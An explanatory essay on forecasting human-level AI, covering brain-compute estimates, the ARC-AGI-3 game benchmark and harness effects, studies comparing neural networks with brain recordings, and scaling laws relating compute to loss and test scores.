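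By November 2009 the fastest supercomputer ran at about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, well above Moravec's estimate but far below Bostrom's. Ordinary AI researchers had much less computing power. The GTX 280 card in Raina and colleagues' experiment sustained at most about 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and would have had to be almost 400 times faster to reach even Moravec's estimate.

These figures are all speeds, but a network also has to learn. If a machine as fast as a brain needed 20 years of experience, as a person does, it would perform about 6 × 10²² operations in that time on Moravec's estimate and 6 × 10²⁵ on Bostrom's. The fastest supercomputer of 2009 would have needed about 14 months to perform the smaller number of operations and more than 1,100 years to perform the larger.

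The most compute-intensive of the 2010 systems in Epoch AI's table used 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a million times less than the smaller amount, 6 × 10²² FLOP. If training compute had kept doubling every 21 months, as it had until then, it would have reached that amount in the mid-2040s and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the early 2060s. These dates are only a rough guide, because an artificial network might learn much more or less efficiently than a person. Still, someone who expected human-level ability by the 2020s was also relying, knowingly or not, on faster growth in compute or on methods that needed less of it.

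### IBM's "cat brain"

In November 2009, IBM researchers led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, the outer layer of its brain. The largest run described in their paper, *The Cat Is Out of the Bag*, had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, and used a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. The simulated neurons sent each other pulses, and the synapses could change strength. The simulation ran much slower than a real brain.

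Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project in Switzerland, wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer and called the announcement a hoax. He objected that the simulated neurons were mere points, without the branches and ion channels that shape how real neurons respond, and that connecting a huge number of them didn't make a cat's brain. The scale wasn't new either, since Eugene Izhikevich had simulated 100 billion such neurons in 2005.

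Blue Brain had taken the opposite approach. According to Bostrom, it aimed to simulate a single column of 10,000 neurons in detail and in real time on a machine that performed 22.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or more than 2 billion FLOP/s per neuron. He estimated that simulating a whole brain this way would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. That fits a brain with 10 billion neurons, about as many as in the cortex. With the 100 billion neurons he assumed elsewhere, it would take ten times as many operations per second.

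Markram had a professional interest in insisting on biological detail, but he was right that matching the number of neurons and synapses doesn't reproduce a brain. His objection was about whether the simulation worked like a brain, however, and a network of neurons modelled as simple points might still have great ability. The systems that Bengio and LeCun favoured used even simpler units. For anyone interested in ability, the more serious problem was that IBM's simulation did nothing that a cat does. Modha and colleagues had shown that a supercomputer could store and update a network of this size, which was a real achievement in computing, but not that the network could learn anything useful.

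The small digit-reading networks of the time were better evidence about what neural networks could do than a simulation with about a million times as many connections, because only the small networks had test scores.

### Putting dates on it

Few people published dated forecasts, but Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, gave one on his blog in December 2009. He thought roughly human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, the year he had been naming for about a decade. His probability-weighted average was 2028, and he put a 90 percent probability on the years from 2018 to 2036.

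Legg deserves credit for stating a testable range and for not pushing his date back each year, as many forecasters had done. But the range was narrow for the evidence. He left only about a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive after 2036 or never. Estimates of the necessary computing speed alone varied by a factor of a thousand, even excluding the more detailed brain models, and nobody knew which learning method would work.

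Bostrom was more cautious by then. His 1998 paper had set out a case for superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, within the first third of the century. In a postscript of March 2008 he explained that he had only meant to present one side. All things considered, he gave it less than a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033. (His target was more demanding than Legg's, though he expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI.)

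Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed a larger group of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in March 2009. They published the results in *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011). Most respondents expected human-level AI within the coming decades. The median respondent thought there was an even chance that by about 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. The respondents disagreed strongly about when the milestones would be reached and in what order.

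The survey can't show what AI researchers in general believed, because it covered only twenty-one people, and researchers who doubted that human-level AI was possible had little reason to attend. It offers even less support for neural networks, because a majority of the respondents preferred designs that combined several approaches over any single technique. Even among people who had chosen to work towards human-level AI, only a minority expected it to come from neural networks alone.

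## Have larger neural networks become more like the brain?

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that write software, work on open problems in mathematics and learn unfamiliar games. Their range of abilities is much closer to a person's than that of the digit-reading networks of 2009, but their inner workings have moved less toward the brain's. Networks get better at predicting brain activity as they grow from very small to medium size, but most studies find little or no gain from making them larger still.

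### Learning a game without instructions

A network can do well on a test because its training covered similar questions. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he built a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI to measure this. The foundation behind the tests defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

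*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, a set of 135 small games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. On each turn the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

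The score for each level depends on how many moves the player needs:

level score = (moves a typical successful person needs / moves the system needs)²

If a person needs 10 moves, a system that needs 20 scores 25 percent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third. The amount of computation a system does between moves does not affect its score.

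In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent on the 55 games used to test commercial models. A system would score about the same if it finished only the first level of four games, as efficiently as a person. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both tests let the model carry its own notes from turn to turn, so the scores are roughly comparable.

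Astra also scored 99.9 percent, but with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes, while this one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. With it, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets compared the 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in OpenAI's preferred harness, 34 points more than its best result in the standard one.

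The standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike. But people remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so a test that discards a model's reasoning gives it a handicap that people don't have. OpenAI had already complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Even without the extra memory, the best score rose more than a hundredfold in six months.

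The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person might well fail some of them.

It is also hard to know how new the games were to Astra. The test games are private, so a developer can't train a model on the answers, but could generate millions of similar games and train on those. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the first two versions, by accident or on purpose. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the tests' scheme for matching numbers to colours, although its instructions mentioned neither the scheme nor the test. ARC Prize doesn't discuss whether Astra was trained on similar games.

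ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they leave out most of the real world's complexity. Astra's run in the standard harness cost about $475 per game, while human testers earned about $13 per game they attempted, plus a small bonus for finishing. The energy a brain uses in one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent at household electricity prices.

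### Can networks handle what they haven't seen?

The abilities of large networks remain uneven. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved long-standing mathematical problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture, and completed the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. But the same model scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Critics take these gaps as a sign that networks depend on having been trained for a task, while supporters expect the gaps to close.

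*ARC-AGI-3* gives a detailed version of the critics' case. In March 2026, language models that answer without first working through a problem were still doing badly on the simple 2019 puzzles, despite years of growth in size and training data. Models improved sharply only when developers trained them to reason before answering. Even then, according to the paper, they reason well only in fields where they already have enough knowledge and where their answers could be checked exactly during training. Human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field in this way.

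Astra's result weakens the last part of this argument. ARC Prize had expected even an AI that could solve the games to need many more moves than people, and admits it was wrong. The claim about size has held up better, because it concerns making models larger without the new reasoning methods.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples and need to be combined with systems that manipulate symbols. Astra did well on games that were at least partly new, but it used symbols to do so. It invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans, and in a separate test that let it run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and search programs. This counts against the claim that networks can't cope with novelty. They may still need symbols to do so, but Astra produced its symbols without help.

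Yann LeCun makes a different objection. He thinks language models lack a world model, an understanding of how things behave that would let them predict the results of their actions and plan ahead. He also thinks text is a poor source for learning one. Astra's notes look very much like a world model, since they recorded how the parts of a game interacted and the order in which moves had to be made. But LeCun's argument about the physical world still stands, because a grid that changes only when the player moves is far easier to model than a kitchen or a street.

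### How to compare a network with a brain

To compare inner workings, researchers show people or monkeys a set of images, or play them stories, while recording their brain activity. They give the same material to a network and record the activity of its units. Then they look for a linear formula that predicts the brain from the network, by choosing weights W that minimise

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where X is the network's activity, Y is the brain's, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. Finally they apply the formula to new images or stories and calculate the correlation between predicted and recorded activity.

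Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because brain recordings are noisy. The highest correlation it could reach is the noise ceiling. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, estimate it by playing the same story several times:

ceiling = 1 / √(1 + noise / (N × signal))

where N is the number of repeats, and noise and signal are the amounts of variation in the recording that a model could not and could explain. If there is ten times as much noise as signal and researchers average ten repeats, the ceiling is 0.71. A raw correlation of 0.35 would then be about half of what is possible.

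In 2014 Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the monkey's visual system, although nobody had trained the networks on brain data. This raised the hope that networks would become more brain-like simply by getting better at their tasks.

### Vision: similar mistakes, different neurons

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested this hope with more than 600 vision networks, most of which they trained from scratch under controlled conditions. They compared the networks with recordings from four areas of the monkey's visual system and checked whether the networks confused the same objects as primates do. They divided each result by the highest possible score to put all results on a scale from 0 to 1.

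They fitted one curve to the match with behaviour and another to the match with neurons:

behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × c^(−0.06)

neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × c^(−0.16)

where c is training compute divided by 10¹³ FLOP. The curves give these values:

| Training compute | Match with behaviour | Match with neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 0.54 | 0.45 |
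| No limit | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Larger networks made mistakes more like a primate's, but their match with neurons levelled off at about half the maximum. All the designs ended near the same level, and so did networks that learned without labels. Convolutional networks matched the brain fairly well even before training, which suggests that some of the similarity comes from their design rather than what they learn.

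Gokce and Schrimpf predict that the match with behaviour will approach perfection at large scales. Halving the remaining gap, however, takes about 100,000 times as much compute, and a score of 0.9 would need very roughly 10³² FLOP, about 200,000 times the largest known training run. They warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

Adding data helped more than enlarging the network. With ten times the compute, the most efficient way to improve the overall match is to use about five times as much data and a network twice as large.

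Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025). They trained versions of DINOv3, a vision network from Meta, and compared them with functional MRI (fMRI) scans, which track changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Eight people had each looked at 10,000 photographs in the scanner. The average correlation rose with every increase in size, from 0.096 for a network with 21 million parameters to 0.101, 0.105 and finally 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion.

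These differences were statistically reliable but small. A network about 50 times as large scored 11 percent higher, and the last increase in size added only 0.002. Raugel and colleagues did not divide these scores by a noise ceiling, so it isn't clear how much higher they could have gone. Their largest network, with 7 billion parameters, averaged only 0.09, though perhaps across different parts of the brain. Their numbers fit a flattening curve about as well as they fit steady improvement.

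In both studies, network size matters most for the later stages of processing. In the human scans, larger networks matched the brain better mainly in frontal regions, which are far from the first visual areas.

### Language: when size starts to mislead

Antonello and colleagues first found that larger language models were clearly better at predicting brain activity. Three people listened to 20 hours of podcast stories in a brain scanner. Within one family of models, predictions of the listeners' brain activity improved by about 15 percent between 125 million and 30 billion parameters, then levelled off.

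The plateau may be due more to the method than to the models. Larger networks have more units per layer, so the formula has more weights to fit. Antonello and colleagues had 33,000 data points for each place in the brain. They used each unit's activity at four time delays, which gave about 29,000 inputs for the model with 30 billion parameters and about 37,000 for the next one up. Beyond 30 billion parameters, the formula had more weights than data points, which makes predictions worse. More scanning would help far more than larger models. Ten times as many stories improved predictions by 122 percent, compared with about 4 percent for ten times as many parameters.

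A large model can also seem more brain-like than it is because the formula can use more units. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by selecting the same number of units from each of eight models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Size then no longer reliably predicted how well a model matched the brain's language areas. This is the strongest reason to doubt the gains found earlier in larger models, because it suggests that extra units produced at least part of them.

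AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that the raw scores fell by half when they tested the formula on entirely new topics instead of new sentences from familiar ones. In this stricter test, models with random weights still scored about 50 percent as high as trained ones. During training, the models' match to the brain rose along with their knowledge of grammar and then levelled off, while their world knowledge and reasoning kept improving.

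Newer models show the same pattern. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) used scans of nine people listening to stories. In the Qwen2.5 family, models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters had practically identical scores for predicting brain activity, and both beat a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 0.07 on a scale adjusted for noise. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 3-billion one. But each model received at most the previous 20 words of the story, so larger models could not score higher by following a long plot.

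*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) used scans of many more people (112), who listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. It too found no consistent gain as models grew from about 7 billion to 14 billion parameters.

By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 language models and found that larger ones, and those with more training data, resembled brain activity more closely. It used a different method, which checks whether the network and the brain treat the same pairs of sentences as similar. AlKhamissi and colleagues consider this method unsuitable for current language recordings, partly because it is worse at distinguishing a model given the real text from one given random words. Their objection makes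 the positive result less convincing but doesn't disprove it.

A better match with the brain doesn't always go with greater ability. When Oota and colleagues compressed models, for instance by storing their weights with fewer bits, the models got worse at grammar and at following a discussion, but most still predicted brain activity as well as before. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained models to match the brain less well, and the models lost some of their skill with language. Perhaps the features that predict brain activity are necessary for good language skills but not sufficient.

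Some similarities concern how a network is organised. Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by looking for regions that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of non-words. *The LLM Language Network* (2025) applies the same test to the units of language models. Disabling just 1 percent of a model's units, chosen this way, disrupted its ability to predict text. The approach worked less well for reasoning, as disabling units chosen with a test for demanding thought made some models worse at mathematics but not others.

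### A hundred million words

People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. A child hears up to about 100 million words by the early teens. LLaMA, one of the models in the podcast study, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly 10,000 times as many words. Children also learn by seeing, touching and getting answers to their questions, so word counts exaggerate the difference in available information, though it is still very large.

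Language models seem to use much of the extra text to gain knowledge rather than to learn grammar. BabyLM, a contest that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text. In its first year, the best entry did about as well on a test of English grammar as Llama 2, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, but somewhat worse on tests of broader understanding.

In *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. This helps explain why the match stops improving. The brain's language areas seem to deal mostly with the structure of language, which a model can learn from about as many words as a child hears growing up, while other parts of the brain handle most of the knowledge and reasoning that take far more data to learn.

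The gap is harder to measure in vision. DINOv3 reached half of its final match with the brain after about 800 million images. A person who looks at three new things a second for 16 hours a day would take nearly 13 years to see that many. Seeing every image in the full training run, counting repeats, would take more than 600 years at that rate.

### From the brain's speed to a date

The older estimates of the brain's computing speed ranged over many orders of magnitude. In a 2020 review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith compared several estimation methods, including versions of Bostrom's synapse count and Moravec's extrapolation from the retina.

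Another method uses the brain's energy consumption to limit how much computation it could be doing. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations per second than that. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s was unlikely to be needed.

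If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs about 6 × 10²³ in 20 years. GPT-3's training in 2020 used about half that many, and GPT-4's used about 30 times the brain's total, yet GPT-4 did not have an adult's range of abilities. So either the networks learned less from each operation than people do, or evolution had already done much of the brain's learning, or the estimate of the brain's speed is too low.

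Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, allowed for such possibilities in a forecast she drafted in 2020. She considered several estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The lowest was based on what one brain computes while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, covered the nervous systems of all animals over evolution. Those in between mostly estimated the compute needed to train a network that performs about as many operations per second as a brain.

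Cotra gave each answer a probability. She then assumed that better algorithms would gradually reduce the compute needed, while cheaper chips and larger budgets would increase the compute available. For each answer, the forecast date is the year when the compute available exceeds the compute needed. Combining these forecasts gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022, she moved that date to about 2040.

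An error in the brain estimate matters less when compute grows faster. If the true requirement is 100 times higher than estimated, the date is about 13 years later when compute doubles every two years, but less than three years later when it grows fivefold per year.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the whole approach was unsound. He argued that the date AI arrives depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge, and that only the first follows a steady trend. The compute a machine would need can't be inferred from the brain's speed, he argued, because the two work so differently. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A chip can carry out billions of steps one after another, and a designer who understood intelligence could use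 that to get by with far fewer operations.

In 1988, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, and he expected strong AI by about 2010. By November 2009, the fastest supercomputer was about 180 times as fast as his estimate for the brain, but strong AI did not exist.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the forecast was more useful for setting rough bounds than for predicting a year. If even very wasteful training methods would become affordable within the century, transformative AI this century is likely. That is a reasonable defence, but it gives up most of the precision that made the forecast attractive. Yudkowsky took his objection to mean that AI might arrive sooner than brain-based estimates implied, but if we don't know how much compute is needed, it could just as well arrive later.

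Later events partly support each side. Networks acquired broad abilities once their training compute reached and then passed the amount a brain might use while growing up, roughly in line with Cotra's lower estimates. But much of the recent progress came from changes that nobody could have predicted from an estimate of the brain's speed. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent when only the harness and the reasoning setting changed, and the higher-scoring run cost about $7,000 less.

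## Do neural networks get better when they are given more computing power?

Neural networks get better with more computing power if they also get enough training data, but each further gain takes much more compute than the last. Single comparisons aren't enough to establish this. The networks that Cireşan and colleagues trained to recognise digits mostly improved as they grew, but the largest network that Coates and colleagues trained recognised faces slightly less well than a smaller one. Scaling laws provide more general evidence because each is based on a series of controlled experiments.

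### The price of halving the error

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, fitted such laws for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They took a leading design for each task and trained it on larger and larger parts of the data, roughly doubling the amount each time. For each amount, they searched for the network size that worked best. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields the error followed a power law:

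error = a × m^(−b)

where m is the number of training examples, a is a constant that depends on the task and the design, and b determines how fast the error falls. In speech recognition b was 0.30, so doubling the data cut the error by 19 percent, and halving the error took about ten times as much data. In predicting the next word b was only 0.066. Doubling the data cut the error by 4 percent, and halving it would have taken about 39,000 times as much data.

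Better designs lowered the whole curve but hardly changed its slope. Two very different networks for predicting words had almost the same exponent as each other, and so did two speech networks.

Hestness and colleagues varied the amount of training data and the size of the network rather than compute, but increasing either takes more compute. The size of their best word-prediction networks grew roughly as m^0.7, where m is the amount of training data, so the compute for one pass through the data grew roughly as m^1.7. This implies that the error fell approximately as compute to the power −0.04.

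Kaplan and colleagues found a similar exponent for transformers. Their networks had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their training sets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent. With the best network size for each budget, the loss was

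L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. The shape of the network mattered little. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

By this formula, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, since x^(−0.05) = ½ when x = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20.

### A floor under the loss

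The formula can't hold forever, because it would eventually bring the loss to zero, and nobody can predict every next word of a text. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this, although their data showed no sign of the curve flattening.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included a floor. They trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

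L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. The other two terms are the reducible loss, which comes from having too small a network and too little training.

Their published constants were wrong, because the fitting program had stopped too early and because they had rounded the results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

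L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

If developers divide compute optimally between model size (N) and training data (D), the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α+β), or about −0.18, where α and β are the scaling exponents for N and D. Halving this loss therefore takes about 49 times as much compute.

The two figures differ mainly because Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, which implies that halving the loss takes a million times the compute, is for the total loss, while the 49-fold figure is for halving only the reducible loss. Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions, has a predicted loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible, so no amount of compute could halve the total. With 49 times the compute, the total would fall to 1.90, or by about 4 percent.

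Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the floor on loss with a standard error of 0.03, a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss. It is therefore easier to predict a planned model's total loss than how far that loss will be above the floor.

### More compute, badly spent

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the network 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. They recommended this even though, in their results, the loss fell slightly faster with data than with network size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger network also needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, which favours putting more of the extra compute into size.

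Hoffmann and colleagues found that network size and data should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. They attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Training works best if this rate falls to a low value by the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, so when they measured a network partway through, its updates were still large and its loss was higher than that of a short run whose schedule matched its length.

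Gopher, a 2021 language model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same amount of compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. According to the corrected formula, a model with the right balance of parameters and training tokens could have matched Gopher's loss with about half its compute.

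The formula also shows why enlarging a network can help less than expected. Even an infinitely large network trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a reducible loss of 0.13, not much below Chinchilla's 0.16. More compute gives better results only if developers use part of it to train on more data.

Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at Gopher's scale and none at intermediate scales. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used almost 900 times as much compute as Chinchilla, so the Hoffmann experiments can't show whether the same curve continues that far.

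### Small changes in loss, large changes in ability

A loss of 1.97 instead of 2.00 sounds trivial. On a test of predicting Wikipedia text, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so Chinchilla's loss was only about 4 percent lower. Yet it did 7.6 points better on MMLU and 10.7 points better on BIG-bench, a collection of more varied tasks. (The Wikipedia comparison may flatter Chinchilla, which trained on more text and could have seen more of the test material.)

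Abilities can seem to appear suddenly even when a model improves steadily, partly because many tasks require a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right 80 percent of the time and errors are independent, it completes a ten-step task 11 percent of the time. The completion rate rises to 35 percent with 90 percent accuracy per step, and to 90 percent with 99 percent accuracy per step.

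Scores also have a minimum and a maximum. In Hestness and colleagues' image experiments, networks with fewer than about 25 training images per category did no better than guessing. Near the top of a test, networks have little left to gain, and some questions have wrong or ambiguous answers. Scores rise quickly in between, so a plot of scores against the logarithm of compute is S-shaped.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted such a curve to 809 language models. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and converted them to log-odds:

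log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a model's test score by 0.79. A model scoring 2 percent would rise to about 4 percent, one at 25 percent to 42, one at 50 percent to 69, and one at 90 percent to 95. The same increase in compute can therefore seem to help very little or a lot, depending on how hard the test is for the model.

### What published models can tell us

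Controlled experiments cover only a few designs and mostly modest amounts of compute. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues searched 1,058 papers for the error of published networks and the compute they used, to see whether compute mattered across the field.

Of 166 models for the ImageNet contest, 62 had usable figures. A regression of the logarithm of their error on the logarithm of the computation in one pass through the network explained 43 percent of the variance, where 100 percent would mean that every model lay exactly on the line. Cutting the error by a factor of k took about k⁹ times as much computation, with a 95 percent interval for the exponent of 7 to 13.9. This analysis mainly measures how much computation a network needs to run and leaves out how long it trained.

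A second analysis estimated training compute from the hardware and the training time. These estimates explained 29 to 68 percent of the variance on five tests, with only 13 to 43 models for each. The exponent was 7.7 for answering questions, about 14 for ImageNet, and around 50 for detecting objects, recognising names in text and translating from English to French.

| Quantity | Source | Fall with 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
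|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss, language models | Besiroglu and colleagues | 34% | 49× |
| Error, answering questions | Thompson and colleagues | 26% | about 200× |
| Error, ImageNet (compute per pass) | Thompson and colleagues | 23% | about 500× |
| Total loss, language models | Kaplan and colleagues | 11% | about 1 million× |
| Error, object detection | Thompson and colleagues | about 5% | about 10¹⁵× |

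The figure for object detection is too extreme to take literally. Compute estimates based on hardware and training time contain many random errors, which flatten the fitted line and make compute look less useful than it is.

Published models also differ in much more than compute. A network from 2019 usually has more compute, newer methods and more data than one from 2015, and often comes from a richer laboratory with more experienced engineers. A regression on compute alone attributes the effects of all these to compute. When Thompson and colleagues added publication date to their ImageNet regression, it explained another 12 percent of the variance and did not weaken the link with compute. Adding the date controls for some of these differences, but it doesn't identify which laboratories had better data or people.

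Publication bias can make compute look more or less useful than it is. Researchers rarely publish a network that does no better than one that uses much less compute, which makes compute look more useful. They also publish small networks mainly when the method is unusually good, which has the opposite effect.

Thompson and colleagues also used their curves to predict how much compute future progress would need. Reducing the ImageNet error from 11.5 to 5 percent would take 100,000 times as much compute if the power law held. An exponential curve fitted the past data about equally well but implied 10¹³ times as much. Because the two predictions differ by a factor of 100 million, neither is much use as a forecast. The data are better evidence that past improvement had required large increases in compute than that progress was about to stop.

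### Chess, weather and oil

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for the same pattern in computing generally. Most of the systems they studied were not neural networks.

| Field | Gain with 10 times the compute | Variance explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
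| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | error about ⅓ °F lower | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's oil drilling | success rate 43 points higher | 85% | 33 |

Elo is a rating of playing strength. A player rated 242 points above an opponent would score about 80 percent in a long match. In each field, every improvement of a given size required multiplying computing power by the same factor, so steady progress required it to grow exponentially.

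Correlations over time normally can't show that compute caused the gains. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers in these fields had tested the effect directly. American weather forecasters, for instance, can run a calculation for two hours instead of one to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast. While planning the hardware for Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, its team estimated that making it ten times faster would add 200 Elo points, close to the figure in the table.

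This is a good argument that compute helps, but it doesn't justify the percentages. The chess regression leaves only 12 percent of the variation to be explained by everything else, including better algorithms. The same paper mentions a study in which a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1994, while Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do so. Algorithms and computers improved over the same decades, so the regression counts much of the improvement from algorithms as improvement from compute.

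The oil figures have a similar problem. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, the success rate should have risen by about 230 points, which is impossible because a rate can't rise by more than 100. The estimate works only because the researchers also assumed that drilling became harder by 14 points a year, as companies used up the easy sites. Because these two large effects nearly cancel, a small error in one produces a large error in the other. The researchers had also planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because their data were too sparse or unreliable.

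### Do the leading developers simply have more compute?

Mertens and colleagues tried to separate the effect of compute on models' scores from the effects of release date and developer. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45 percent among 122 models from ten major developers. Differences between companies explained 14 to 34 percent, depending on the sample.

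The 32 percent probably understates the effect of training compute. Most of the 809 entries are adapted versions of 211 base models, and each version usually has the same compute figure as its base. Compute can't explain differences between versions with the same figure.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the period they studied, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. They estimate that the extra compute alone would have raised the log-odds by 2.9, but GPT-4.5 was relatively inefficient in its use of compute.

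That result depends on an outsider's guess about GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues put it at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, whereas Epoch AI's table lists 2.1 × 10²⁶, about 19 times less. With Epoch AI's figure, compute grew about 250-fold between the two models instead of nearly 5,000-fold. At the same 0.79 per factor of ten, that growth would account for a rise of about 1.9, or three quarters of the total. Compute would still be the largest single cause, but better methods and data could explain much more of the rise.

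When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose figures came from that source, compute was still the main driver of frontier progress. But this also removed important closed models, which are the ones in question.

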